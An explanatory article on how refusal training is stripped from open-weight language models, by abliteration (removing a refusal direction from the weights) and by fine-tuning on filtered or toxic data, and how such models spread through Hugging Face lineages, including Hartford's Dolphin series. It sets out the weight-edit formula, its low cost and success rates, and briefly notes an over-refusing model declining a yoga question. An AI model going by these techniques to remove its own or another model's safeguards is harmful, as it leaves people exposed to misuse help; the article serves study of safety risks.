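# Abliterated and uncensored open-weight models as ancestors of later models

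## Refusals, open weights and how one model is made from another

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Before releasing such a model, a company usually trains it to refuse requests the company treats as harmful, such as a request for help with making a weapon. Other people deliberately remove the refusals and publish the result as a new model. Hobbyists and small companies can then combine the altered models with other models, train them further and repackage them. Someone who downloads a model made several steps later may therefore get one descended from a model without refusals, and may not know it.

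### What weights are, and how a model comes to refuse

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in that calculation, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. They start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the calculation and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Whatever the model learns from the text is stored in the weights. Anyone who has the weights file, which is about 15 gigabytes for a 7B model, and the description of the architecture, which is usually public, has the whole model.

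A pretrained model only continues text. As Raschka explains, it may respond to a question by repeating it, adding a second question or writing both sides of a conversation, since all of these are plausible continuations. Developers turn it into an assistant through a further stage called post-training. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they usually train the model first on examples of instructions with good answers, then adjust it towards the answers that people prefer when they compare several. Some of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Developers may also train the model on attempts to trick it, a safeguard that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as effective but still open to attack.

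A model can be taught to refuse with little data. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta that already refused most harmful requests, on 256 extra safety examples, and the share of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe answer fell from 6.2% to zero. They think pretraining has already given the model both knowledge of harmful content and an internal representation of it, so post-training only has to connect that representation to a refusal instead of an answer. If they are right, the knowledge remains after safety training, and a model that loses its refusals can still use it.

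### Why anyone who holds the weights can change this

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. A downloaded model comes without these protections, but it keeps its refusal training, which is stored in the weights. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) defines "uncensoring" as targeting this trained refusal behaviour rather than external filters. Because no part of the file is locked, anyone who has the weights can continue the training with different examples, using the same procedure as the original developer, or edit the weights directly.

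Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. After release, the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what, and a correction reaches only the users who choose to install it. A single modified copy can reach a great many people. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

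Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced actors can misuse them. The freedom that lets someone delete refusals also lets researchers inspect a model, offices keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of a small language adapt a model that its maker never tuned for them.

### Three ways to make a new model from an old one

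**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a variant that takes less computing power, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter, which people can share separately or merge into the model. In either case, subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the task vector, a list of every change the fine-tuning made to the weights.

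**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models without any training. If B stands for the weights of a common starting model and W₁ and W₂ for those of two fine-tunes, one standard method computes

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B),

where the expressions in brackets are the task vectors and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each goes in. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.54 in one fine-tune and 0.48 in the other. With both λ at one half, the merge gets 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.51. The computer repeats this for every weight. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, observe that all the mainstream methods come down to such weighted sums, exactly or nearly so, although some first discard part of each task vector. The parents must normally have the same shape, and they usually share an ancestor, which keeps their weights very close together. Refusals that a parent has lost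 therefore enter the sum as one ingredient among others. How the resulting model behaves is something one has to test.

**Quantization** stores the same model at lower numerical precision, so it takes up less space and runs on cheaper hardware. Bin Adil and Aamir report that one quantized copy of Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, is 4.4 gigabytes. The copy was made from that one parent model without any new training.

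The family tree of Mistral-7B illustrates these terms. Mistral-7B is a pretrained model, and other developers made fine-tunes of it, including NeuralHermes. Someone then merged NeuralHermes with a second Mistral fine-tune, using a method called slerp, and published the result as NeuralPipe-7B-slerp. The two fine-tunes are NeuralPipe's parents. Mistral-7B is also its ancestor, a term that covers parents and all earlier generations, and NeuralPipe is a descendant of all three models. The proportions of the two parents vary from layer to layer, but Bin Adil and Aamir estimate them at about 64 to 36 over the whole model. The quantized copy of Mistral-7B is on a separate branch. If someone had removed the refusals from one of the two fine-tunes before the merge, NeuralPipe would have had an uncensored parent, but its files would have looked much the same to a casual visitor.

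### The model card and the tree

Most of this activity happens on the Hub, a site where the company Hugging Face hosts models for anyone to download. Bin Adil and Aamir put the number of model repositories there at 2.9 million in July 2026. That figure includes image and speech models, as well as copies of models.

A model card is the page that describes a model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it is a text file that starts with a block of structured fields, such as language and licence, followed by prose on the model's uses, limits and training data. In the base-model field, the publisher can name the model from which the new one was made, or several models if the new one is a merge. If the publisher doesn't state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, the Hub's software infers it. Visitors can follow links from a model to its parent and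 from a parent to the models that name it as their base.

The family tree on a model's page comes from this field, not from any inspection of the weights. For example, in *Add base model metadata*, Hugging Face staff member davanstrien proposed filling in the missing field for another organisation's model and explained that this would make a model tree appear.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses such declarations to reconstruct family trees across 1.86 million models. One example starts from an IBM Granite model and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes have children. This pattern is fairly typical, since quantized copies are much less likely than fine-tunes to have children. A few lineages run to nearly forty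 generations.

All of this depends on voluntary entries. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", and Laufer and colleagues found one for only 67% of models. Nobody checks the base-model field, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of those models have no parent to name, so the figure doesn't measure concealment. If one publisher leaves the field empty, every later model on that branch loses its recorded link to everything above the gap, even if its own publisher filled in the card carefully.

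### Three kinds of model that answer harmful requests

Researchers often describe a model by its response rate, the share of harmful test prompts it answers without refusing. A high response rate can have quite different causes.

The model may be a pretrained one that nobody taught to refuse, though such models can still refuse many harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 study on the forum LessWrong, tested three pretrained models on 100 harmful instructions and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. On average the models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Readers suspected that the models had seen chatbot transcripts or filtered text in pretraining. Consistent with that, Pythia 12B, whose training text is public, refused only 13%. But LLaMA 1, one of the original three, was trained on text collected before ChatGPT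 came out and still refused about half, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand.

An uncensored model is one whose refusals somebody deliberately removed or trained around. The two main methods are abliteration and uncensored fine-tuning. Abliteration edits the weights so that they no longer write to the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that largely controls whether it refuses. Uncensored fine-tuning trains a model on data with the refusals deleted or harmful answers added. It can start from a pretrained model, which has few refusals to begin with, so the maker removes refusals from the data rather than from the model. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on the Hub up to March 2026. It keeps these separate from merges and compressed copies, since compressing an uncensored model doesn't remove any refusals.

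The model may also have lost its refusals by accident. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful test prompts that the model answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Their recipe was rough, since it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With a LoRA adapter, the unsafe share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems also weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful data did.

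Accidental loss of refusal also seems to be shallow. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples brought the unsafe share back to zero after the 100-example run. Measurements inside the model showed that the refusal signal still built up through the middle and late layers, but the signal to comply rose earlier and stayed higher. The tests covered models of seven to eight billion parameters from two families, so larger models may behave differently.

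If a model with an uncensored parent answers most harmful prompts, it may have inherited this behavior from the parent or acquired it through its maker's own fine-tuning. The response rate alone is not enough to tell which. One would have to fine-tune a model with an ordinary parent in the same way and compare the two.

### The claim in three parts

The suspicion that uncensored models spread unseen through the Hub combines three premises:

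1. People often use uncensored models as parents of new models.
2. The missing refusals survive in the descendants.
3. The publishers of the descendants do not disclose this on the model cards.

Each premise can be true or false independently of the others. Uncensored models could be popular parents, but if later training or the other model in a merge restored the refusals, their many descendants would be little cause for concern. Refusals could stay lost through every generation but matter little because hardly anyone builds on these models. The first two premises could also both be true while every model card names the uncensored parent.

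The premises also need more precise definitions before evidence can test them. "Often" might mean that many uncensored models have descendants, or that many models on the Hub have an uncensored ancestor. Because the Hub is so large, the first could easily be true without the second. The answer also depends heavily on whether quantized copies count as descendants. Survival is a matter of degree, since a descendant may refuse half as often as an ordinary model of its family. Disclosure can mean a plain warning that the model lacks refusals, or only an entry in the base-model field that a reader would have to trace back through several generations.

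## Abliteration: removing refusal by editing the weights

Abliteration grew out of a finding about how refusal works inside a chat model. As a model processes text, it holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Each layer takes in this list and adds to its numbers. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Moving in a given direction in that space changes the numbers in fixed proportions. Earlier researchers had found directions that track the sentiment, topic or truth of a text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal.

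### The refusal direction

They ran each model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and averaged the activations over each group. If μ stands for the harmful average and ν for the harmless one, the refusal direction is

r = μ − ν.

The subtraction largely cancels out what the two groups have in common, such as the form of an instruction. This difference alone shows only that the activations vary with the type of request. To test whether r affects behaviour, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations while the models were running.

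In one experiment, the researchers removed the part of every activation that lies along the direction r, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The unaltered models had refused nearly all of these. With r removed, the models refused far fewer and produced unsafe text instead. Llama-3 8B, for example, had declined to write an article falsely claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, but wrote one after the change. In the other experiment, the researchers added r to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models started refusing those. Gemma 7B, a Google model, would no longer list the health benefits of yoga and responded that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

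Arditi and colleagues found both effects in all 13 chat models they tried, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They regard this as proof that such a direction exists, and think there are probably better ways to find it. They are also unsure what it represents. The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when researchers manipulate it, but inside the model it could just as well represent "harm" or "danger".

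### From a direction to an edited file

Subtracting r from the activations requires special software every time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights once gives exactly the same result.

Many of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W takes in a list of numbers a and writes the product Wa to the running total. Let r now have length 1. The edit replaces each matrix that writes to the running total with

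W′ = W − r rᵀ W.

The term rᵀW measures how strongly W writes along r, and multiplying it by r gives the part of W that does so. The edit subtracts that part. Multiplying the new matrix by rᵀ confirms that nothing is left of it:

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr) rᵀW = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0.

The middle step works because rᵀr is the squared length of r, which is 1. The output W′a therefore has no component along r for any input a. If every matrix that writes to the running total has this property, the total can never have a component along r, the refusal direction.

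A toy example with two dimensions makes this concrete. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then:

- rᵀW = (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) = (2, 3).
- r rᵀW has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4).
- W′ has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6).
- rᵀW′ = (0.48 − 0.48, −0.48 + 0.48) = (0, 0).

For the input a = (1, 0), the original matrix gives (2, 1), which is two units along r plus one unit along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix gives (0.8, −0.6), so the edit has removed the part along r and left the perpendicular part unchanged. The edit removes one of two output dimensions in this example but only one of several thousand in a real model, so it is at least plausible that most other abilities survive.

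The method involves no training and, unlike fine-tuning, no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing for a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than five dollars.

### What the edit leaves in place

If Guo and colleagues are right about how safety training works, abliteration should leave a model's knowledge intact. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tests this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the refusal direction made the model less likely to refuse when it had to answer in its own words, but hardly changed the probability it gave to the correct letter in the multiple-choice version.

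Abliteration doesn't teach a model anything. A model too weak to do a dangerous task before the edit will attempt it afterwards and mostly fail. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The model may also keep an internal representation of harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the activations of three chat models of seven to eight billion parameters at two points, the last word of the user's request and the end of the formatting markers that follow it. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for refused harmful requests at the first point and those for answered harmless requests at the second. So the activations seem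 to reflect first whether a request is harmful and then whether the model will refuse it.

To test whether harmfulness and refusal are separate directions, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Normally the model answers no. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction left it at no, although the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. If the two were one direction, both pushes should have had the same effect.

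Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the internal signal of harmfulness. A detector built on that signal did about as well as Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. But they tested only fine-tuned models and trick prompts, not abliterated weights. Since r comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, it may well contain some of the harmfulness signal, so abliteration could damage that signal more than fine-tuning does.

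### More than one direction

Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found regions of activation space, which they call concept cones, where every direction controls refusal. These cones had up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. On this account, the difference of means is one of many directions that control refusal.

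In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models Than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds. Some were on safety grounds, while others occurred because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. They computed a direction for each kind and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. Removing the directions had less uniform effects, and some components of refusal remained.

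Refusal is more complicated in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested such models on 100 harmful instructions they had refused. Changing the activations had more effect when the model could write its reasoning again than when the original reasoning was kept. Compliant reasoning written with altered activations also influenced the answer when the model then ran with normal ones. Refusal in these models therefore depends partly on the text they have just written. Abliteration may partly avoid this problem, because the edited weights also produce the reasoning.

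All of this is consistent with the original experiments. Removing one direction can switch off most refusals even if refusal involves several directions, provided the rest of the mechanism depends heavily on that one. Finding out how often this is the case requires counting refusals in edited models.

### How many refusals disappear

Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Qwen 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 8.5% of the requests before the edit and 78.0% after it. Llama-2 70B went only from 0% to 4.4%. But the test used each model's default system prompt, a hidden text placed before the conversation, and Llama-2's contains explicit safety instructions. Without the system prompt, the edited Llama-2 answered 62.9%. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the system prompt out, so the higher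 figure is more relevant here.

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, ran four automated tools on 16 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For half of the models, he only checked whether the tools worked at all. For the other eight, he counted how many of 100 harmful prompts each model still refused after one of the tools had edited it. The counts ran from 2 to 54, with a median of about 25. Zephyr-7B had the lowest count, but safety was not an explicit aim of its training, so it may have had little refusal behavior to remove. Young identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", which also appear in answers that give a warning and then comply. In a separate check, the share of prompts answered was 72% when measured by phrase counting and 96% when measured by a trained classifier.

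The developer of one removal tool says newer models are harder to edit. Young tested this claim a year later with five pairs of older and newer releases. The same automatic judge decided which of 972 harmful prompts each model refused. The table shows the results for the four pairs of larger models, averaged over three methods that remove one or more refusal directions.

| Family | Older release: refused before → after | Newer release: refused before → after |
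|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 77% → 31% | 90% → 42% |
| Gemma | 88% → 61% | 89% → 66% |
| OLMo | 83% → 21% | 84% → 58% |
| Mistral Small | 56% → 14% | 74% → 13% |

Only the OLMo pair clearly supports the claim. The newer Qwen model kept more refusals but had also started with more. The small increase in the Gemma pair came entirely from Young's own set of prompts about malicious code, and it reversed on public test sets. A fourth method, which works without a refusal direction, gave a different pattern, leaving 26 points less refusal in the newer Gemma model than in the older one, and 34 points more in the newer Qwen model. These figures are rough because Young edited each large model only once per method, and when he repeated the procedure on two small models, the share of refused prompts typically moved by 9 points and by as much as 25.

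Part of the resistance comes from the models' architecture rather than their safety training. Gemma and OLMo models multiply each number in a matrix's output by a separate factor before adding it to the running total. If the factors in the toy example were 1 and 2, the clean output (0.8, −0.6) would become (0.8, −1.2). Its component along r would then be 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48 instead of zero, so the scaling would restore some of the refusal direction. When Young adjusted one of the methods to account for this scaling, refusals fell by a further 3 to 20 points in all four models, but the gap between the two OLMo releases remained.

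He also tested eight abliterated models that other people had already published on the Hub, and four of them refused less often than his own best edit of the same original model. One based on the newer Qwen model refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for his best, and one based on the newer OLMo model refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. People build on the published models, so a figure from a controlled study with a fixed budget can easily understate how completely a popular uncensored parent model has lost its refusals.

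Safety training may be harder to remove if it starts during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained with different combinations of safety measures. The measures were filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational or cautionary material, tagging harmful passages, and including dialogues with refusals. The version with all four still refused most of 50 harmful prompts after abliteration. The version with only filtering and rewriting had refused the most before abliteration, but answered many of the prompts afterwards.

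Agnihotri and colleagues could test these measures only in this small model, and they altered its activations at run time rather than editing its weights. The same procedure also removed refusals from two widely used open-weight models, GLM-4 and Llama-3.3, with the largest drop in Llama-3.3. It had no effect on Qwen3, but an edited Qwen3 model answered 75 of 100 harmful prompts in Young's 2025 comparison, which suggests that a model can resist one version of abliteration and not another.

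### What it costs

On standard tests of ability, most edited models score about as well as the originals. Arditi and colleagues found that the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 points on both MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across the 42 edited models in Young's 2026 study, each model's average score on five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Refusals of harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42.

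Abliteration sometimes damages a model's abilities badly. In Young's 2025 comparison, one tool cut the GSM8K score of Yi-1.5-9B from 70.9% to 52.1%, while another raised it to 72.4%, so the damage can depend on which tool is used.

Unreviewed community measurements show a similar pattern. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares ten abliterated versions of one Google model, published by different people. The original model answered 21.0% of 400 harmful prompts, mostly those requesting copyrighted text or misinformation, and none of those about chemical and biological weapons. The edited versions answered between 45.8% and 89.8% overall, and between 18% and 100% of the chemical and biological ones. They scored 0 to 22.4 points lower than the original on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some also got stuck in their reasoning. The original failed to finish 8% of the mathematics problems,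 while the worst edited version failed to finish 38%.

The next table shows both refusal and ability. It uses the response rate throughout to make the studies easier to compare, but their prompts and judges differ, so figures should be compared only within a row.

| Source | Edited models | Response rate before | Response rate after | Change in ability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama-2 70B, with system prompt | 0% | 4% | MMLU +0.1, GSM8K +1.5 |
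| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 72B, with system prompt | 9% | 78% | MMLU −0.7, GSM8K +0.8 |
| Young, 2025 | Mistral-7B | – | 84% | MMLU −0.3, GSM8K −0.2 |
| Young, 2025 | DeepSeek-7B | – | 84% | MMLU −0.5, GSM8K −4.5 |
| Young, 2025 | Yi-1.5-9B | – | 75% | MMLU −1.6, GSM8K −18.8 |
| Young, 2026 | 42 edits of ten models | 10–44% | 10–99% | −4.2 to +0.9, average of five tests |
| Abliterlitics, unreviewed | ten edits of Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 46–90% | MMLU-Pro 0 to −22.4 |

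Even edits that do little other damage often lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models that Arditi and colleagues edited, and by 2.0 to 17.2 points in all ten community versions of Gemma 4 12B. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test's questions, which cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, are close to the kind that models refuse. Making a model less likely to refuse may also make it less likely to contradict the premise of a question.

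Abliteration also causes changes that tests of ability don't detect. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested two models and their abliterated versions on a task that doesn't involve refusal, predicting whether each of 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall in the coming weeks. Across 21,600 predictions, no model refused. Given identical information, the abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose markedly in Qwen. No version predicted the market well, so the shift reflects a change in inclination rather than skill.

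The work is an independent researcher's draft and covers two models edited by the same person, so it can't show how general the effect is. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. Anyone who builds on such a model can inherit packaging faults like this one as well as the changes to its weights.

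### The change is in the file

In their first experiments, Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal with software that intervened while the model ran. Without that software, the model would refuse again. The maker of an abliterated model instead saves the edited matrices in place of the old ones. The result is an ordinary weights file with the same number of parameters, and it runs in the same programs as the original. It contains no filter to switch back on and no separate add-on to remove.

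Every copy of the abliterated model contains the edited weights W′, and fine-tuning starts from them. Merging the model with others brings in the task vector −r rᵀW for each edited matrix, along with the parents' other contributions. This happens even if the person using the model doesn't know it was abliterated. Only a further change to the weights can bring refusals back.

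## Uncensored fine-tunes and the Dolphin series

Uncensored fine-tuning, which changes the training data rather than editing the weights, is about a year older than abliteration. Eric Hartford explained the method in *Uncensored Models* (May 2023) after many people had asked how he made his models. He later created Dolphin, the best-known series of this kind.

### Filtering the refusals out of the data

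In early 2023, developers could make an assistant cheaply by taking a pretrained model, such as Meta's LLaMA, and training it on questions with answers from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had declined some of the questions, so the new assistants also learned when to refuse and in what words. Hartford gives an example from the training data of WizardLM, one of these assistants. The prompt is an instruction to play a spy and hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and the answer is a refusal to assist with espionage.

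Hartford deleted as many such answers as he could find, along with answers he considered biased, and trained LLaMA on the rest. He followed WizardLM's published procedure as closely as possible so that his model would differ mainly in its data. He adapted his filter from a script that someone else had written to do the same for Vicuna, another assistant. Training the smallest version, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, took a little over a day on four rented processors. He also published versions with 13 and 30 billion parameters. The Hugging Face page for a quantized copy, *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*, reproduces his original model card, which says he removed responses containing "alignment / moralizing".

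The mathematics of training shows what the filter can and can't do. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(answer | question),

where p is the probability the model gives to the answer in the data, and the sum runs over all the examples. Deleting the refusals deletes their terms from the sum. Nothing in L then rewards the model for refusing, but nothing penalises it either. The model becomes more compliant with harmful requests only to the extent that it generalises from the helpful answers it sees to other questions. If the pretrained model already had some tendency to refuse, as the three models in *Base LLMs refuse too* did, part of it may survive.

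In June 2023, Hartford wrote that two of his models "despite being trained with no refusals, were still refusing". He concluded that the pretrained models had formed opinions of their own from their training text. Imperfect filtering of the training data could also be part of the explanation. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found eight scripts that people had used to filter datasets. The scripts search for a total of 227 fixed phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", so they would miss a refusal worded differently.

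Biased answers are harder to filter than refusals. One reader of Hartford's essay asked how to recognise them automatically, and whether removing them would simply replace one bias with another.

### Filtered data and toxic data

Makers of uncensored fine-tunes can also add harmful answers to the data. Lin and colleagues call a dataset "de-aligned" if someone removed refusals and moralising from it, and "toxic" if it contains harmful content. Toxic data affects L more directly, because each harmful answer adds a term that rewards the model for giving it.

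Toxic datasets were a more common choice than de-aligned ones. Lin and colleagues identified 398 toxic datasets on the Hub and traced 454 models to them, compared with 161 de-aligned datasets and 183 models. These counts are estimates, because a classifier assigned most of the labels, largely from publishers' descriptions. The model counts also leave out many models, because datasets were named for only 637 of the 1,620 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found had been made by training or fine-tuning.

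Many of the datasets are made from older ones. Publishers created 53 of the de-aligned datasets by merging existing de-aligned datasets, and 28 of the toxic ones by combining or cutting down existing toxic datasets. Another 28 toxic datasets came from websites such as Reddit and role-play forums, and language models generated 55. For 11 of those 55, the publisher credited an uncensored model. Dolphin 2.8, for example, generated a collection published as "racist-dataset".

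Lin and colleagues used 55 harmful prompts to test 12 uncensored models made by training or fine-tuning. On average, these models responded to 78% of the prompts, compared with 21% for the models they came from. For 12 abliterated models, the average was 68%, compared with 13% for their parent models. The samples are too small to show that fine-tuning works better than abliteration.

The test may also favour filtered models, because it counted a reply as a refusal if the reply contained one of the 227 phrases from the filtering scripts. A model trained on data without those phrases might refuse in words that the test would miss. However, two language models rated the harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o's average rating rose from 1.7 for the parents to 4.4 for the fine-tunes. The increase in harmful answers is therefore real, even if the exact response rate is uncertain.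 The published figures don't separate models trained on filtered data from those trained on toxic data.

### What a descendant inherits

Filtered fine-tuning and abliteration can produce similar response rates but leave different weights behind. Let B stand for the weights of a pretrained model, F for the changes made by training on filtered data, and S for the changes made by a company's full post-training, including its safety training. Then the weights are

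- B + F for a filtered fine-tune of the pretrained model, and
- (B + S) − r rᵀ(B + S) for each edited matrix of an abliterated assistant.

The abliterated model still contains S, so its descendants inherit the company's post-training, except that the edited matrices can't write to the refusal direction r. Any part of the refusal mechanism that reads r or works without it is still there. The filtered fine-tune doesn't contain S, so its descendants have no company safety training to recover, and a maker who wants a descendant to refuse requests has to train it to do so. That might not take many examples if Guo and colleagues are right about pretraining.

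Many uncensored fine-tunes don't start from a pretrained model. The parent models that Lin and colleagues tested answered only 21% of the harmful prompts, while the pretrained models in *Base LLMs refuse too* answered about half. The prompts differed, but the gap suggests that most of the fine-tunes came from finished assistants. The weights of such fine-tunes are B + S + F′, where F′ is whatever change the new training had to make to override the refusals. These models probably have more in common with abliterated models than fine-tunes of pretrained models do, and may well keep the internal signal of harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues measured.

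A fine-tune also passes on everything else it learned from its data, such as coding skills or a conversational style. Someone may choose an uncensored fine-tune as a parent model for those traits and end up with a model that also lacks refusals.

The datasets can spread without the weights. Anyone can fine-tune a new pretrained model on an old filtered dataset, and the result will lack refusals for the same reason the first model did. Lin and colleagues found that each dataset named on the model cards of uncensored models was used to train about five of these models on average, while the most popular, Capybara, was used for 87. Two models trained on Capybara may have no common ancestor, so a family tree built from the base-model field doesn't show their connection. Such a tree also doesn't show the link between Dolphin and a model trained on text that Dolphin generated.

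### Hartford's reasons

Hartford calls alignment, by which he means a model's trained refusals and values, a good thing for general purposes. He thinks a public chatbot should resist explaining how to build bombs or make methamphetamine, and notes that alignment also protects the company behind the chatbot legally and politically. His essay gives four reasons why unaligned models should also exist.

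His first reason is that models trained on ChatGPT's answers absorb the values OpenAI gave it, which he describes as those of American popular culture with a progressive slant. He thinks every country, religion and political party should be able to have its own model. Second, he argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses. Novelists write about murder and torture, adults may want erotic role-play, and a person can be curious about how bombs work without wanting to build one. Third, he argues that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, as a toaster or a knife does, with the user responsible for the result.

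He calls the fourth reason "composability". People who want to give a model their own values need one that follows instructions but doesn't already have someone else's. He writes, "Without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of."

This last reason matters most for ancestry, because it means Hartford intended his uncensored models as bases to which others would add the refusals they wanted. His own work was consistent with this. In the same month he published Samantha, a companion model he designed to refuse sexual role-play and requests for help with illegal acts, and he declined when people asked him to uncensor it.

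The argument depends on someone adding the alignment. A person who merges an uncensored model for its writing style, or fine-tunes it on medical questions, has no particular reason to add it.

### Dolphin from 2023 onwards

Hartford announced Dolphin on 2 July 2023. Microsoft researchers had trained a model called Orca on detailed explanations written by GPT-4. Hartford expected Microsoft to keep the training data private, so he and a group of volunteers recreated it. They took questions from FLANv2, a collection of language tasks, and obtained about a million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5. They then filtered out "alignment, refusal, avoidance, and bias". Hartford released the dataset under a licence that allows commercial use and suggested that users add a "personalized alignment LoRA" to the finished models.

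The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later gave Hartford a grant and sponsored the training of Dolphin 2.2 70B. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* describes him as a former Microsoft engineer and reports that the firm didn't disclose the amount of the grant or take a stake in return.

The method and the starting models changed over time:

| Release | Starting model | How the makers dealt with refusals |
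|---|---|---|
| First Dolphin models, as planned in July 2023 | LLaMA, Falcon, MPT and XGen, 7 to 65 billion parameters | Filtered data |
| Dolphin 2.2 70B | StellarBright, a model in the Llama 2 family | Filtered data |
| Dolphin 2.9 and 2.9.1 | Llama 3 | Filtered data |
| Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, 2025 | Mistral Small 24B | Fine-tuning and a direct edit of the weights |
| Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano | Trinity Nano, from the company Arcee AI | Reinforcement learning |

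The model cards for the versions based on filtered data disclose the missing refusals. On the Hugging Face page for *Dolphin 2.2 70B*, Hartford calls the model uncensored, says he filtered the dataset "to remove alignment and bias", and advises users to add their own alignment layer before offering the model as a service. The pages for *Dolphin 2.9 Llama3 8b* and its 70-billion-parameter version repeat this almost word for word. The *Dolphin 2.9.1 Llama 3 8b* page warns that the model will comply with any request, "even unethical ones".

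This advice is for people who run the model as a service, and it has little effect on models later built from the weights. If a company puts a filter in front of Dolphin or adds a separate adapter, the original Dolphin file doesn't change, and anyone who merges or fine-tunes that file starts without the added protection.

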